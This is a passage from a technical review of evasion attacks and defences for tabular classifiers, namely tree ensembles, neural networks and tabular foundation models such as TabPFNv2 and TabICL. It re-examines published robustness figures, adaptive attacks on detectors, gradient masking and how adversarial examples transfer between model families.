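Djilani and colleagues compare their defended models with adversarially trained networks. Their introduction gives STG's robust accuracy on the loan data as 81.5%, but a table in the latest version of the same paper gives 13.4%. The lower figure is close to the 12.1% that Simonetto and colleagues found for STG.

The 81.5% comes from a table in an earlier version, which listed each network with the training method that had supposedly done best under CAA. That table gave STG's clean accuracy as 82.6%. *TabularBench* reports similar figures for STG with adversarial training and CTGAN data, 82.0% clean and 81.2% under CAA. The earlier table's loan figures for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME are also within about 1.5 points of those for their CTGAN versions. The latest table instead uses adversarial training without synthetic data, which gives STG a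 clean accuracy of only 16.7%. The 81.5% almost certainly belongs to a network trained with CTGAN data, and it remained in the introduction after the table changed.

It is also a poor comparison for AICL, because the matching STG network in *TabularBench* rejects about 58% of good borrowers, compared with 31% for the defended TabPFNv2. RLN with plain adversarial training is a closer match, with a false-positive rate of 39%. Under CAA, RLN keeps 63.0% accuracy, or 91% of its correct rejections, while TabPFNv2 keeps 41.2%, or 68% of its correct rejections. RLN's advantage on loans therefore looks real, although it trained on about 915,000 loans and TabPFNv2 had at most 10,000 in its context.

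The models rank differently on phishing pages. Under attack, TabICL with AICL keeps 75.6%, with a false-positive rate of about 6%. Adversarially trained TabTransformer, RLN and VIME keep between 56% and 70%, with false-positive rates of 8% or 9%. STG keeps 90.0%, but flags 22% of legitimate sites. TabICL's lead over TabTransformer, RLN and VIME could shrink under an attack with gradients that are effective against TabICL.

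## Defended tree ensembles under attack

A defence for a tree ensemble can change how the trees are trained or add a component, such as a detector or a vote, to the trained ensemble. Robust training still produces an ordinary tree ensemble, so the exact attack runs on it without modification. If the defence adds a component, the attack's objective has to include it, which few evaluations of tree defences have done.

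### Choosing a split after the attacker has moved

An ordinary tree learner tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes, often measured by Gini impurity. With two classes, the impurity of each side is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of its rows in one class. This is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The learner averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by their numbers of rows, and picks the threshold with the lowest average. A robust learner instead scores each threshold by the highest average an attacker could produce by moving rows within reach of it.

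In a hypothetical example, six past applicants have incomes of 20, 23, 41, 43, 44 and 60 thousand. The correct decision was to reject the first three and approve the others. The attacker can change any income by up to 3 thousand.

| Threshold | Impurity, no attack | Incomes that can cross | Impurity, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 0.40 | 20, 23 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| 42 | 0.00 | 41, 43, 44 | 0.50 |
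| 43.5 | 0.25 | 41, 43, 44 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.40 | None | 0.40 |

The ordinary learner splits at 42, which separates the classes perfectly. But if the applicant on 41 moves above that threshold and those on 43 and 44 move below it, each side holds equal numbers of both classes and the split is useless. The robust learner splits at 32, which wrongly approves the applicant on 41 with or without an attack, but no applicant can cross that threshold.

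The best choice of threshold depends on which applicants cheat. Creditworthy applicants have no reason to understate their income, and if only the first three applicants can move, the thresholds 32 and 42 tie at 0.25. The lender would then do better with 42, which makes no mistakes on honest applications.

Chen and colleagues proposed robust splitting for forests and boosted trees in 2019, and Vos and Verwer followed with GROOT in 2021. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) explain that GROOT finds the best robust split in constant extra time, while Chen and colleagues' method needs logarithmic time or a heuristic. Both methods optimise one split at a time, so the finished ensemble still needs testing.

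Gerlach and colleagues tested the finished ensembles with the exact attack under an L∞ budget. Each cell below gives median accuracy on clean data, then under attack. Robust Boost is a 2019 method by Andriushchenko and Hein that builds robustness into the boosting loss.

| Dataset | Budget | Standard forest | GROOT forest | Chen forest | Chen boosted trees | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
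| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Adult income | 0.0033 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 |

The fraud result is striking, but it comes from a very small attack budget. A forest that fails under changes this small probably has thresholds right beside common values, and those thresholds can be moved slightly without losing accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to the larger changes a fraudster could make. On the income data, the budget was too small to reduce the accuracy of even the standard forest.

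Larger margins can be expensive. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, measured the distance to the closest adversarial example for ensembles with equal numbers of trees and equal depth limits. GROOT had the largest median distance on seven of eight datasets, including these three:

| Dataset | XGBoost: distance, accuracy | Random forest: distance, accuracy | GROOT: distance, accuracy |
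|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.014, 89% | 0.08, 76% | 0.50, 69% |
| HIGGS | 0.0051, 85% | 0.012, 83% | 0.16, 69% |
| Web spam | 0.0014, 99% | 0.0041, 93% | 0.083, 80% |

About 66% of the HIGGS rows belong to the larger class, so GROOT's 69% is only about three points better than assigning every row to that class. Gerlach and colleagues warn about such results, because attacks rarely change the predictions of a model that mostly predicts the majority class.

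GROOT forests trained in at most about three seconds in the experiments, while Robust Boost needed up to 47 minutes. Verifying GROOT and Chen forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. Boosted trees were roughly ten times faster to verify than forests, though the ensembles differed in size and depth, which may explain part of the gap.

### Retraining on Square Attack rows

An alternative is to keep the ordinary learner and train it on adversarial examples. Kantchelian and colleagues did this with adversarial boosting, which expands the training set at every boosting round with new rows that evade the model. This made a digit classifier harder to evade without reducing its accuracy.

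Rajhans and Khawarev tried a version that needs less computation. They ran Square Attack on training rows at the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations, added enough altered rows to equal a quarter of the original data, and retrained. They call this adversarial training, but they generated the examples only once, before retraining, so none targeted the new model's own weaknesses.

XGBoost on the phishing data gained the most from defense. Its Robustness Index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, the index rose by 0.075 for XGBoost and 0.156 for the random forest. The random forest on the phishing data lost 0.049, falling from 0.769 to 0.720. That loss may be partly noise, because the same undefended forest scored 0.793 in the main experiment, not 0.769.

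These figures come from the attack that supplied the training examples, and results under the other two attacks were mixed. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's index rose by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which suggests that training hardened it somewhat against attacks in general. The forest's index rose by only 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump, so training may have hardened it only against Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, and the forest did slightly worse under both attacks.

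The large gain on phishing data may not apply to real pages. If the attack fooled the undefended XGBoost mainly by giving binary features impossible values, such as 0.85, retraining would have moved the model's thresholds towards the middle of the range with almost no loss of accuracy. An exact attack that restricts these features to 0 and 1 would show whether any of the gain remains.

Published results also conflict on whether retraining helps trees at all. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani verified their tree ensembles before and after adversarial training and report that the training made them easier to evade. The effect could depend on both the budget and how the adversarial examples are generated, so a retrained ensemble needs its own exact test.

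### A detector that looks for unusual leaves

Devos, Meert and Davis leave the ensemble unchanged and inspect the leaves that a row reaches. Even a small ensemble has far more possible leaf combinations than its training data can cover. On a housing dataset with 20,600 rows, eight trees of depth five or less allow 385,214 combinations. An adversarial example changes a few features just enough that the row reaches some leaves of the other class instead, and the resulting combination may be unlike any in the training data.

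The detector compares a row x with correctly classified training rows of the class that the ensemble predicts for x. Its score is

OC-score(x) = min over r of the number of trees in which x and r reach different leaves,

where r ranges over those training rows and OC stands for output configuration. If an approved application shares 92 of 100 leaves with its closest match among past approvals, its score is 8. The lender refuses to decide automatically when the score exceeds a threshold τ.

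Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, tested the leaf-score detector on four attacks: LT-Attack, Veritas, the random search Cube, and an exact search for the nearest adversarial example. The AUC for separating adversarial examples from normal rows ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for XGBoost and from 0.85 to 0.99 for GROOT. A simpler detector, which flags rows on which XGBoost is unsure, had an AUC of 0.98 against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, compared with 0.94 for the leaf score. Against Veritas and Cube, which produce confident errors, the simpler detector's AUC fell to 0.63, while the leaf score's was 0.97.

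A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured an AUC of 0.88 for an isolation forest, a detector that splits the data at random and flags rows that separate quickly from the rest. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless traffic, the forest caught only 10.5% of attack traffic.

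None of the four attacks accounted for the leaf score. Devos and colleagues prove that rows with unlikely leaf combinations have higher scores on average, but only by assuming that those combinations are also far from the ones normal rows reach. An attacker who knows the detector would look for adversarial examples that violate this assumption.

### An attack with both conditions in its objective

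Let m(x) be the ensemble's total, which is positive when it approves the row. As with other detectors, the attacker needs an objective that is positive only when both conditions hold:

J(x) = min( m(x), τ + ½ − OC-score(x) ).

The ½ is there because a score equal to τ still passes. Veritas maximises only m(x), so it could return a row that the classifier approves with high confidence but the detector blocks.

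A small change to LT-Attack would give a fast search. The search would start from a past application that the ensemble correctly approved, which has a leaf score of zero. It would then move towards the attacker's own row one leaf at a time, making only moves that keep the approval and a leaf score of at most τ. It would succeed if it came within the perturbation budget of that row.

The exact attack can include the detector too, because the detector depends only on leaves and the mixed-integer program already has a variable for every leaf. For a past approval r, let ℓₘ,ᵣ be the variable for the leaf that r reaches in tree m. With M trees, the extra constraint is

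Σₘ ℓₘ,ᵣ ≥ M − τ,

which requires the altered row to share at least M − τ leaves with r. The attacker solves one program for each past approval and can skip most of them. If the attacker's row can reach only 60 of an approval's 100 leaves within the budget, and τ is 8, that approval can't help. If every remaining program has no solution, no change within the budget can fool both the ensemble and the detector.

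Such an attack needs the training rows or a good substitute. Devos and colleagues found that a tenth of the reference rows gave almost the same detection performance, which suggests that an attacker with similar data might succeed without the training rows. The detector could still be useful if an attacker has to change an input much more to reach a familiar leaf combination. The natural measure of its value is how much it increases the smallest change needed for a successful attack.

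Devos and colleagues did not try an attack with the leaf score in its objective, and no one seems to have published one since. In their 2022 preprint, they used only Veritas to generate adversarial examples, and remarked that the detector "may also inspire novel strategies" for making them.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compare the leaf score with their own detector, Iceman, which uses a verification tool to map regions where small changes to known rows cause errors. Iceman flags new rows in or near those regions. In their threat model, the attacker knows the type of model and its features. An adaptive attacker would also know the mapped regions and look for adversarial examples outside them.

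### Why zero gradients prove nothing

*SHIELD-IDS* relies partly on the zero gradients of tree ensembles, which keep a gradient attack from finding adversarial examples but don't remove those examples. The standard forest on the fraud data also had zero gradients, yet the exact attack reduced its accuracy from 77% to 10%.

The defence, IDS-Anta++, has three layers. An isolation forest screens each network flow and labels suspicious ones malicious. A median filter then replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the table. Finally, six models vote: a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a neural network.

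The evaluation ran FGSM against the neural network and ZOO against the random forest, then sent the altered rows through the defence. Both are transfer attacks against the full system, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. On the CIC-IDS2017 data, accuracy rose from 72.0% for the undefended neural network to 84.5% with the defence. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% in relative terms, but the paper reports it as 17.4 percentage points. The undefended SVM scored 86.5%, higher than the defended system.

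The published precision and F1 scores point to a worse problem. Together with the accuracies, they fit a test set of 200 rows, with 173 in one class and 27 in the other, and averages weighted by class size. The number of correct predictions in each class then follows:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Correct in larger class, of 173 | Correct in smaller class, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended neural network | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
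| Undefended random forest | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Undefended SVM | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |
| Six-model vote alone | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| Full defence | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |

The full defence misclassifies every row in the smaller class. Depending on which class is smaller, it either misses every attack or raises a false alarm on every harmless row. Its accuracy is higher only because it predicts the larger class more often.

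An adaptive attack would have to get past the screen and win the vote. Let s(x) be the isolation forest's score, which must stay at or above a threshold τ, and let x̃ be the row after the median filter. If p₄ is the fourth-highest of the six probabilities for "harmless", the attacker can maximise

min( s(x) − τ, p₄(x̃) − ½ ).

When this quantity is positive, the row passes the screen and at least four models classify it as harmless. Square Attack could maximise it without gradients. A gradient attack could target the SVM, logistic regression and the neural network through the median filter, which passes the gradient to whichever of the three neighbouring values it selects. If that attack fooled all three models, the attacker would need to fool only one of the three tree models to reach four.

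An isolation forest is made of trees, so attacks on tree models apply to it even if, as *SHIELD-IDS* holds, gradient attacks can't target it. *Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents three evasion algorithms and reports that they work on isolation forests as well as supervised tree models. In Zaro's experiments, a search that changed one feature at a time cut an isolation forest's already low detection rate to 0.5%.

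### A different committee for every query

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a randomised ensemble called RESSAP. It ranks features higher when the original model relies on them more and when adding noise to them affects its accuracy less. It then trains sub-models on different selections of high-ranking features, with noise added to the training rows. A random third of the sub-models answers each query.

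The RESSAP paper presents its method as suitable for any type of model, but its experiment didn't test a tree ensemble. It used an SVM as the baseline and 600 synthetic rows with ten features. The only attack was a label-only line search, whose success rate fell from 100% on the SVM to 32.49% on RESSAP. Clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.5%.

Randomness contributed little to this result. Without random selection of the sub-models, the attack succeeded on 35.63% of rows, about three points more. Removing feature selection raised the success rate to 51.45%. The line search was designed for classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, which a committee of models with different features may not have. It could therefore have failed because it was poorly suited to the model.

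Random answers can also make a binary search fail, but the attacker can counter this simply by repeating each query. Suppose the committees give the majority answer 80% of the time. A ten-step search then gets every answer right only 11% of the time. If the attacker asks nine times at each step and takes the most common answer, that rises to 82%.

An evaluator who has the model can remove the randomness. With ten sub-models and three chosen at a time, there are only 120 possible committees, so the evaluator can compute the exact share that accepts a row and use it as the attack's objective. This is Expectation over Transformation without sampling error. A row doesn't have to fool every committee, because the attacker can resubmit it until the defence draws one that it fools.

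### What exact search can settle

For a small enough tree ensemble, an exact attack can determine whether a given row has an adversarial example within the budget. Zaro ran one on two undefended models, a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost model with 300, both trained to detect attacks in CIC-IDS2017 traffic. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, but had to keep integer features as integers and keep minimum, mean and maximum values in order. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker could multiply a typical feature by up to 1.9, and with a budget of 0.5, by up to 5.

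| Budget | Random forest, true detection rate | XGBoost, true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower figure in each range counts only flows for which the solver proved that no evasion exists, while the higher figure also includes undecided flows. In roughly 20,000 searches, the solver found 55 working evasions and left 49 flows undecided. The running time probably stayed manageable because the solver only had to find an evasion within the budget, not the nearest one, and because almost half the features were fixed.

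These models have zero gradients, as did the forest that collapsed on the fraud data, but they are robust under this threat model. Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that many of the models' splits use features the attacker can't change, such as the server's replies. The search did not enforce equations such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing them could rule out some of the 55 evasions, but any proof that no evasion exists would still hold.

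Each proof covers only the region around one known flow. When a whole attack family was missing from the training data, the same random forest caught 76.2% of that family's attacks on average, and XGBoost caught 40.2%.

Zaro also ran PGD on a surrogate network and tested the altered flows on the trees. At a budget of 0.5, the random forest detected 100.0% of them. The exact search found evasions of that forest at the same budget, although the samples differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. PGD could not have supplied the lower end of any range in the table, even if it had failed on every flow.

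## Whether results carry from one model family to another

Two studies give nearly opposite results on whether tree ensembles resist evasion better than neural networks. Zaro trained two neural networks on the same traffic as the random forest and XGBoost. Under a simple search with a budget of 0.5, both tree ensembles still detected more than 99% of the altered attacks, while one network, a 1D-CNN, detected only 18.7%. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of just 0.01, while two neural networks declined gradually as the budget grew.

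Someone who asks whether a result carries over to another family could mean any of three things:

- Can the same attack run on a model from the other family?
- Do adversarial examples made on one model fool the other?
- Does a conclusion such as "this defence works" hold for both?

The rows an attack finds can carry over to another model family even when the attack itself can't. PGD needs gradients, so it can't run on a random forest, but rows that it finds on a network may still fool the forest. Even if the same rows fool both models, the same defence may not protect both.

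### The same attack on nine models

Djilani and colleagues ran CAA on five neural networks, two tree ensembles and two foundation models, with an L2 budget of 0.5 throughout. On the random forest and XGBoost, CAA is the genetic search MOEVA alone, without the gradient attack CAPGD. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on clean rows, then under CAA, for the class that an attacker wants to escape:

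| Family | Model | Loans (LCLD) | Phishing (URL) | Intensive care (WiDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | STG | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| Network | VIME | 67.1 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
| Network | TabTransformer | 70.2 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 46.0 |
| Network | TabNet | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |
| Network | RLN | 68.1 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
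| Trees | Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| Trees | XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| Foundation | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| Foundation | TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |

Knowing a model's family helps little in predicting how it will do. On the loan data, the five networks range from 0.0% to 52.6%, while the three family averages lie within 10 points of each other. On the phishing data, the networks span 49 points and the averages 10. The averages differ more on the intensive-care data, by 22 points, but the networks there span 58.

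The order of the models also changes between datasets. STG comes first on all three, but RLN is last on loans and second on intensive care, and the random forest drops from second to eighth. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the nine models came in the same order on two datasets, is 0.67 between loans and phishing, 0.20 between phishing and intensive care, and exactly zero between loans and intensive care.

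Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. This is true, but they compare two foundation models with only the best of seven specialised ones. On the loan data, both foundation models keep more of their accuracy under attack than four of the five networks.

Some of the differences come from decision thresholds. Before any attack, the random forest detects 49.3% of intensive-care deaths and XGBoost detects 80.4%. Their published precision and recall imply that the forest raises a false alarm for about 5% of survivors and XGBoost for about 19%. The two models rank patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.878 and 0.888. At a lower threshold, the forest would detect more deaths, and an attacker would probably find them harder to hide. Zaro avoided this problem by setting every model's threshold to give 1% false positives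 on clean traffic.

The length of the search also affects the families differently. For the specialised models, Djilani and colleagues found that the number of MOEVA generations mattered mainly on the phishing data and for XGBoost and the random forest, for which no gradient attack was available. The foundation models also lost more than half of their robust accuracy on phishing pages as the search grew from 50 to 200 generations. A foundation model's result also depends on its context. TabPFNv2 became much less robust on loans as its context grew from 1,000 rows to 10,000.

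### When a ranking of families is safe

All the figures under CAA are upper bounds, whereas Zaro's trees also have a lower bound, which makes that comparison safer. The search in question, SimBA, visits one feature at a time, tries adding or subtracting the full budget, and keeps the change if the model's attack score falls. It needs only scores, so it runs unchanged on all four models:

| Budget | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
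|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

At a budget of 0.5, the exact search proved that the trees detect at least 98.8% of altered flows. A stronger attack on the networks could only widen the gap. The trees are therefore more robust than these two networks on this dataset when the attacker controls these features.

At that budget, SimBA also did better than white-box PGD, which left detection rates of 22.0% for the 1D-CNN and 82.4% for the FT-Transformer. An evaluator who attacked the transformer only with PGD, because that model has gradients, would have overestimated its detection rate by about 16 points.

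The forest in *Categorical Robustness Assessment* was only 26.8% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, and 28.0% at 0.1. FGSM needs a gradient, which forests don't have, so the altered rows must have come from another model or an approximation. Thresholds right beside common feature values are a likely cause of the low accuracy, as with the fraud forest in the previous section. At 0.1 the two networks had fallen to 28.7% and 29.6%, so the forest was almost as accurate as they were. The conflict with Zaro could come from the data, the budget or the features that each attack could change, and neither result describes forests in general.

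### Replaying adversarial examples on another model

Adversarial examples have long been known to transfer between different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) measured the share of adversarial examples made for one model that another also misclassified. A single decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with rates between 47% and 89%, and a deep neural network was the most resistant. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) altered loan applications until a neural network changed its decision, then gave them to a random forest. Where the two models had agreed on the original application, 86.1% of the altered versions also changed the forest's decision.

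Djilani and colleagues did this for every pair of their nine models. They saved the rows that CAA had produced against each source model and replayed them on the others. Part of the result for the loan data follows, with the target's accuracy in per cent:

| Source of the examples | VIME | STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean rows) | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
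| VIME | 2.8 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| RLN | 7.9 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| STG | 56.4 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Random forest | 53.4 | 63.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 50.7 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 55.5 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |

Examples made on VIME reduce XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, as low as the direct attack on XGBoost does. They reduce the random forest's to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack, so the direct-attack figure for the forest's robust accuracy was at least 21 points too high. When the models are ranked by their lowest known accuracy on the loan data, the forest drops from second place to fifth. Djilani and colleagues don't remark on this, although they note that VIME's examples work as well on the foundation models as a direct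 attack.

### Checking the correction

The correction holds only if both figures come from the same rows under the same rules. The rows appear to match, because the clean accuracies agree and each model's result on its own examples is within 0.2 points of the direct result. The budget and feature constraints apply to the row, whichever model classifies it, so a row that was valid against VIME is also valid against the forest if both attacks scale the features the same way.

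Validity is less certain because Djilani and colleagues don't state whether they repeated CAA's constraint check during the replay. CAA runs this check after each stage, according to *Attacks*, TabularBench's software documentation.

VIME's own result limits how much this could matter. The attack leaves a row alone if VIME already misclassifies it, and any invalid outputs are counted in the 2.8% that VIME still gets right, so at most 2.8% of the replayed rows could be invalid. Even if the forest misclassified all of them, its robust accuracy under a strict count would be at most 9.3%, still 18 points below the direct result.

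The results probably differ because VIME has gradients. CAPGD alone reduces VIME's accuracy to 3.6%, so it found nearly all the examples that later fooled the forest. When Simonetto and colleagues attacked VIME with MOEVA alone, accuracy stayed at 24.1%, close to the forest's 27.5%. MOEVA was about equally weak against both models, and the forest looked more robust only because nobody could run CAPGD on it.

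Replaying examples doesn't always improve on the direct attack. On phishing pages, the best set of replayed examples left the forest at 76.3%, while attacking it directly with MOEVA reduced it to 48.3%. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's examples reduced the forest to 11.9%, almost the same as the 11.0% from the direct attack.

### Foundation models with unhelpful gradients

Replayed examples also exposed a weakness in TabICL that an attack using its own gradients had missed. On phishing pages, CAPGD left TabICL at 82.9%, but examples made on RLN reduced it to 17.5%, below the 20.2% from the full CAA. RLN's examples came almost entirely from CAPGD, so the attack worked much better with RLN's gradients than with TabICL's, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

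Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, found a similar pattern on medical data. TabPFN seemed more robust than logistic regression and a support vector machine when FGSM and PGD attacked each model directly on the Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset. But adversarial examples made on those two models fooled TabPFN nearly every time. The same happened on Spambase and, mainly at larger attack budgets, on Connectionist Bench, but transfer was mixed on Ionosphere. The experiments had no feature constraints, so they are better evidence about TabPFN's gradients than about realistic attacks.

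A failed transfer is much weaker evidence. In Zaro's experiment, the FT-Transformer detected 97.4% of attacks at a budget of 0.5 when tested with PGD examples from a separate network, but only 66.7% under SimBA. The same PGD examples also failed against the trees, where the exact search showed that almost no evasions existed. The transfer results alone couldn't distinguish these two cases.

### Strong sources and resistant targets

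Transfer can work well in one direction and badly in the other. VIME's examples reduce XGBoost to 10.2%, but XGBoost's leave VIME at 50.7%. Part of any such difference can come from how many examples the source supplies. A rough correction divides the target's loss by the source's own loss:

transfer ratio = (target's clean accuracy − its accuracy on the replayed rows) / (source's clean accuracy − its accuracy under the direct attack).

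The corrected ratio is (67.9 − 10.2) / (67.1 − 2.8), or 0.90, from VIME to XGBoost and 0.28 from XGBoost to VIME, so the asymmetry remains after the correction. The ratio is approximate because the two models misclassify different clean rows and some attacks that fail on the source model may still succeed on the target.

Examples made on STG do little damage to XGBoost, leaving it at 58.5%. CAA fooled STG on only 13.4% of the loan rows, so there were few successful examples to transfer. The transfer ratio from STG to XGBoost is 0.70, much higher than the ratio from XGBoost to VIME. However, the rows where CAA fooled STG may be unusually easy ones that most models would get wrong after a small change, so the high ratio doesn't make STG a good source.

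STG resists transferred attacks. Examples from VIME lower its accuracy on loans by only 3.9 points, a ratio of 0.06, and those from the foundation models lower it by 1 point.

### Possible reasons for good and poor transfer

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons for transfer unknown, but cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that different models learn the same fragile patterns in the data, which predict the label but can be broken by a small change. An example that breaks these patterns would then fool all the models. This would explain why a network's examples can defeat trees, but not why VIME and XGBoost transfer so unequally or why STG resists. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues suggesting that transfer may not be an inherent property of neural networks.

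Transfer may depend as much on the attack as on the model. CAPGD keeps raising the loss within the budget, which tends to produce confident errors. MOEVA also tries to keep the change small, so its examples against XGBoost may barely cross a few thresholds and have little effect on a neural network. This can't be the whole explanation, because CAPGD also found most of TabNet's examples on the loan data, and they left VIME at 47.2%. Nobody seems to have run both attacks on the same source model and compared how well their examples transfer.

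STG's resistance could come from its feature selection, since an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that the network ignores. Djilani and colleagues don't report which features STG kept, so this explanation is also untested.

Two foundation models can also reach their predictions in different ways. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among similar context rows, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the context rows of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Applying TabICLv2's rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations lowered accuracy by 33 points, and the reverse swap lowered it by about 40.

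This could explain why adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two foundation models on phishing pages. Each model's examples leave the other at 67% or 68% accuracy, while examples from RLN, which belongs to a different family, work far better against TabICL. Biloš and colleagues tested the prediction rules by intervening inside the models, and confirmed that perturbations aimed at each rule cause the expected failures. They didn't test one model's adversarial examples on another, and they used a newer version of TabICL. Their account predicts good transfer between TabPFNv2 and Mitra, a third foundation model that also seems to rely on a vote.

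The effect of the context does have a direct test. Djilani and colleagues made examples on a copy of TabPFNv2 with different context rows, then replayed them on the original. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that the dataset had no spare rows:

| Dataset and target | A tenth of the target's context | Other rows from the training data | The target's exact context |
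|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| Loans, TabICL | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 62.2 | – | 25.4 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 53.5 | – | 20.3 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

On the loan data, a copy of TabPFNv2 with the same weights but different context rows is a much worse source of attacks than VIME, whose examples leave the target at 9.9%. Using a source from the same family, or even the same pretrained model, doesn't guarantee good transfer. The paper's text says that other rows from the training data worked better on loans than the exact context, but its figures show the reverse.

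### Whether a defence that helps one family helps another

No published study seems to have applied the same defence to a tree ensemble, a neural network and a foundation model, then attacked each defended model adaptively. In the available comparisons, the defence, the attack or both differ between families.

The closest study is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which applied adversarial training to several intrusion detectors. The average robustness index rose from 0.68 for the undefended models to 0.80. LightGBM, a boosted tree ensemble, reached 0.95, the highest of the adversarially trained models. The higher average doesn't show that the defence helped every family, because some models could have got worse. The evaluation also relied on transfer attacks, which use examples made against other models. Adversarial training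 may have left a model with different weaknesses that these examples missed but an attack on the trained model itself could still find.

Rajhans and Khawarev hardened a neural network by training it on examples from gradient attacks, and trees by training them on examples from Square Attack, with a larger budget for the trees. They also used different attacks in the final tests. Because of these differences, XGBoost's large gain on phishing pages can't be compared with any gain for the network.

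Djilani and colleagues defended networks and foundation models but no trees. Their appendix adds a fourth dataset, HELOC, which records homeowners' credit histories. On HELOC, hardening the context with CAA raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 35.4% and TabICL's from 10.9% to 40.8%. Among the adversarially trained networks, RLN scored 24.5%, STG 15.1%, VIME 10.2% and TabTransformer 2.4%. TabNet scored 100%, but only because it put every applicant in the attacked class.

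On the Lending Club loans, by contrast, adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer kept 63.0% and 69.9%, well above either defended foundation model. TabTransformer, with the same kind of defence, therefore had the best result on one credit dataset and the worst on another. The paper reports no CAA results for undefended networks on HELOC, so it is unclear how much adversarial training helped them there.

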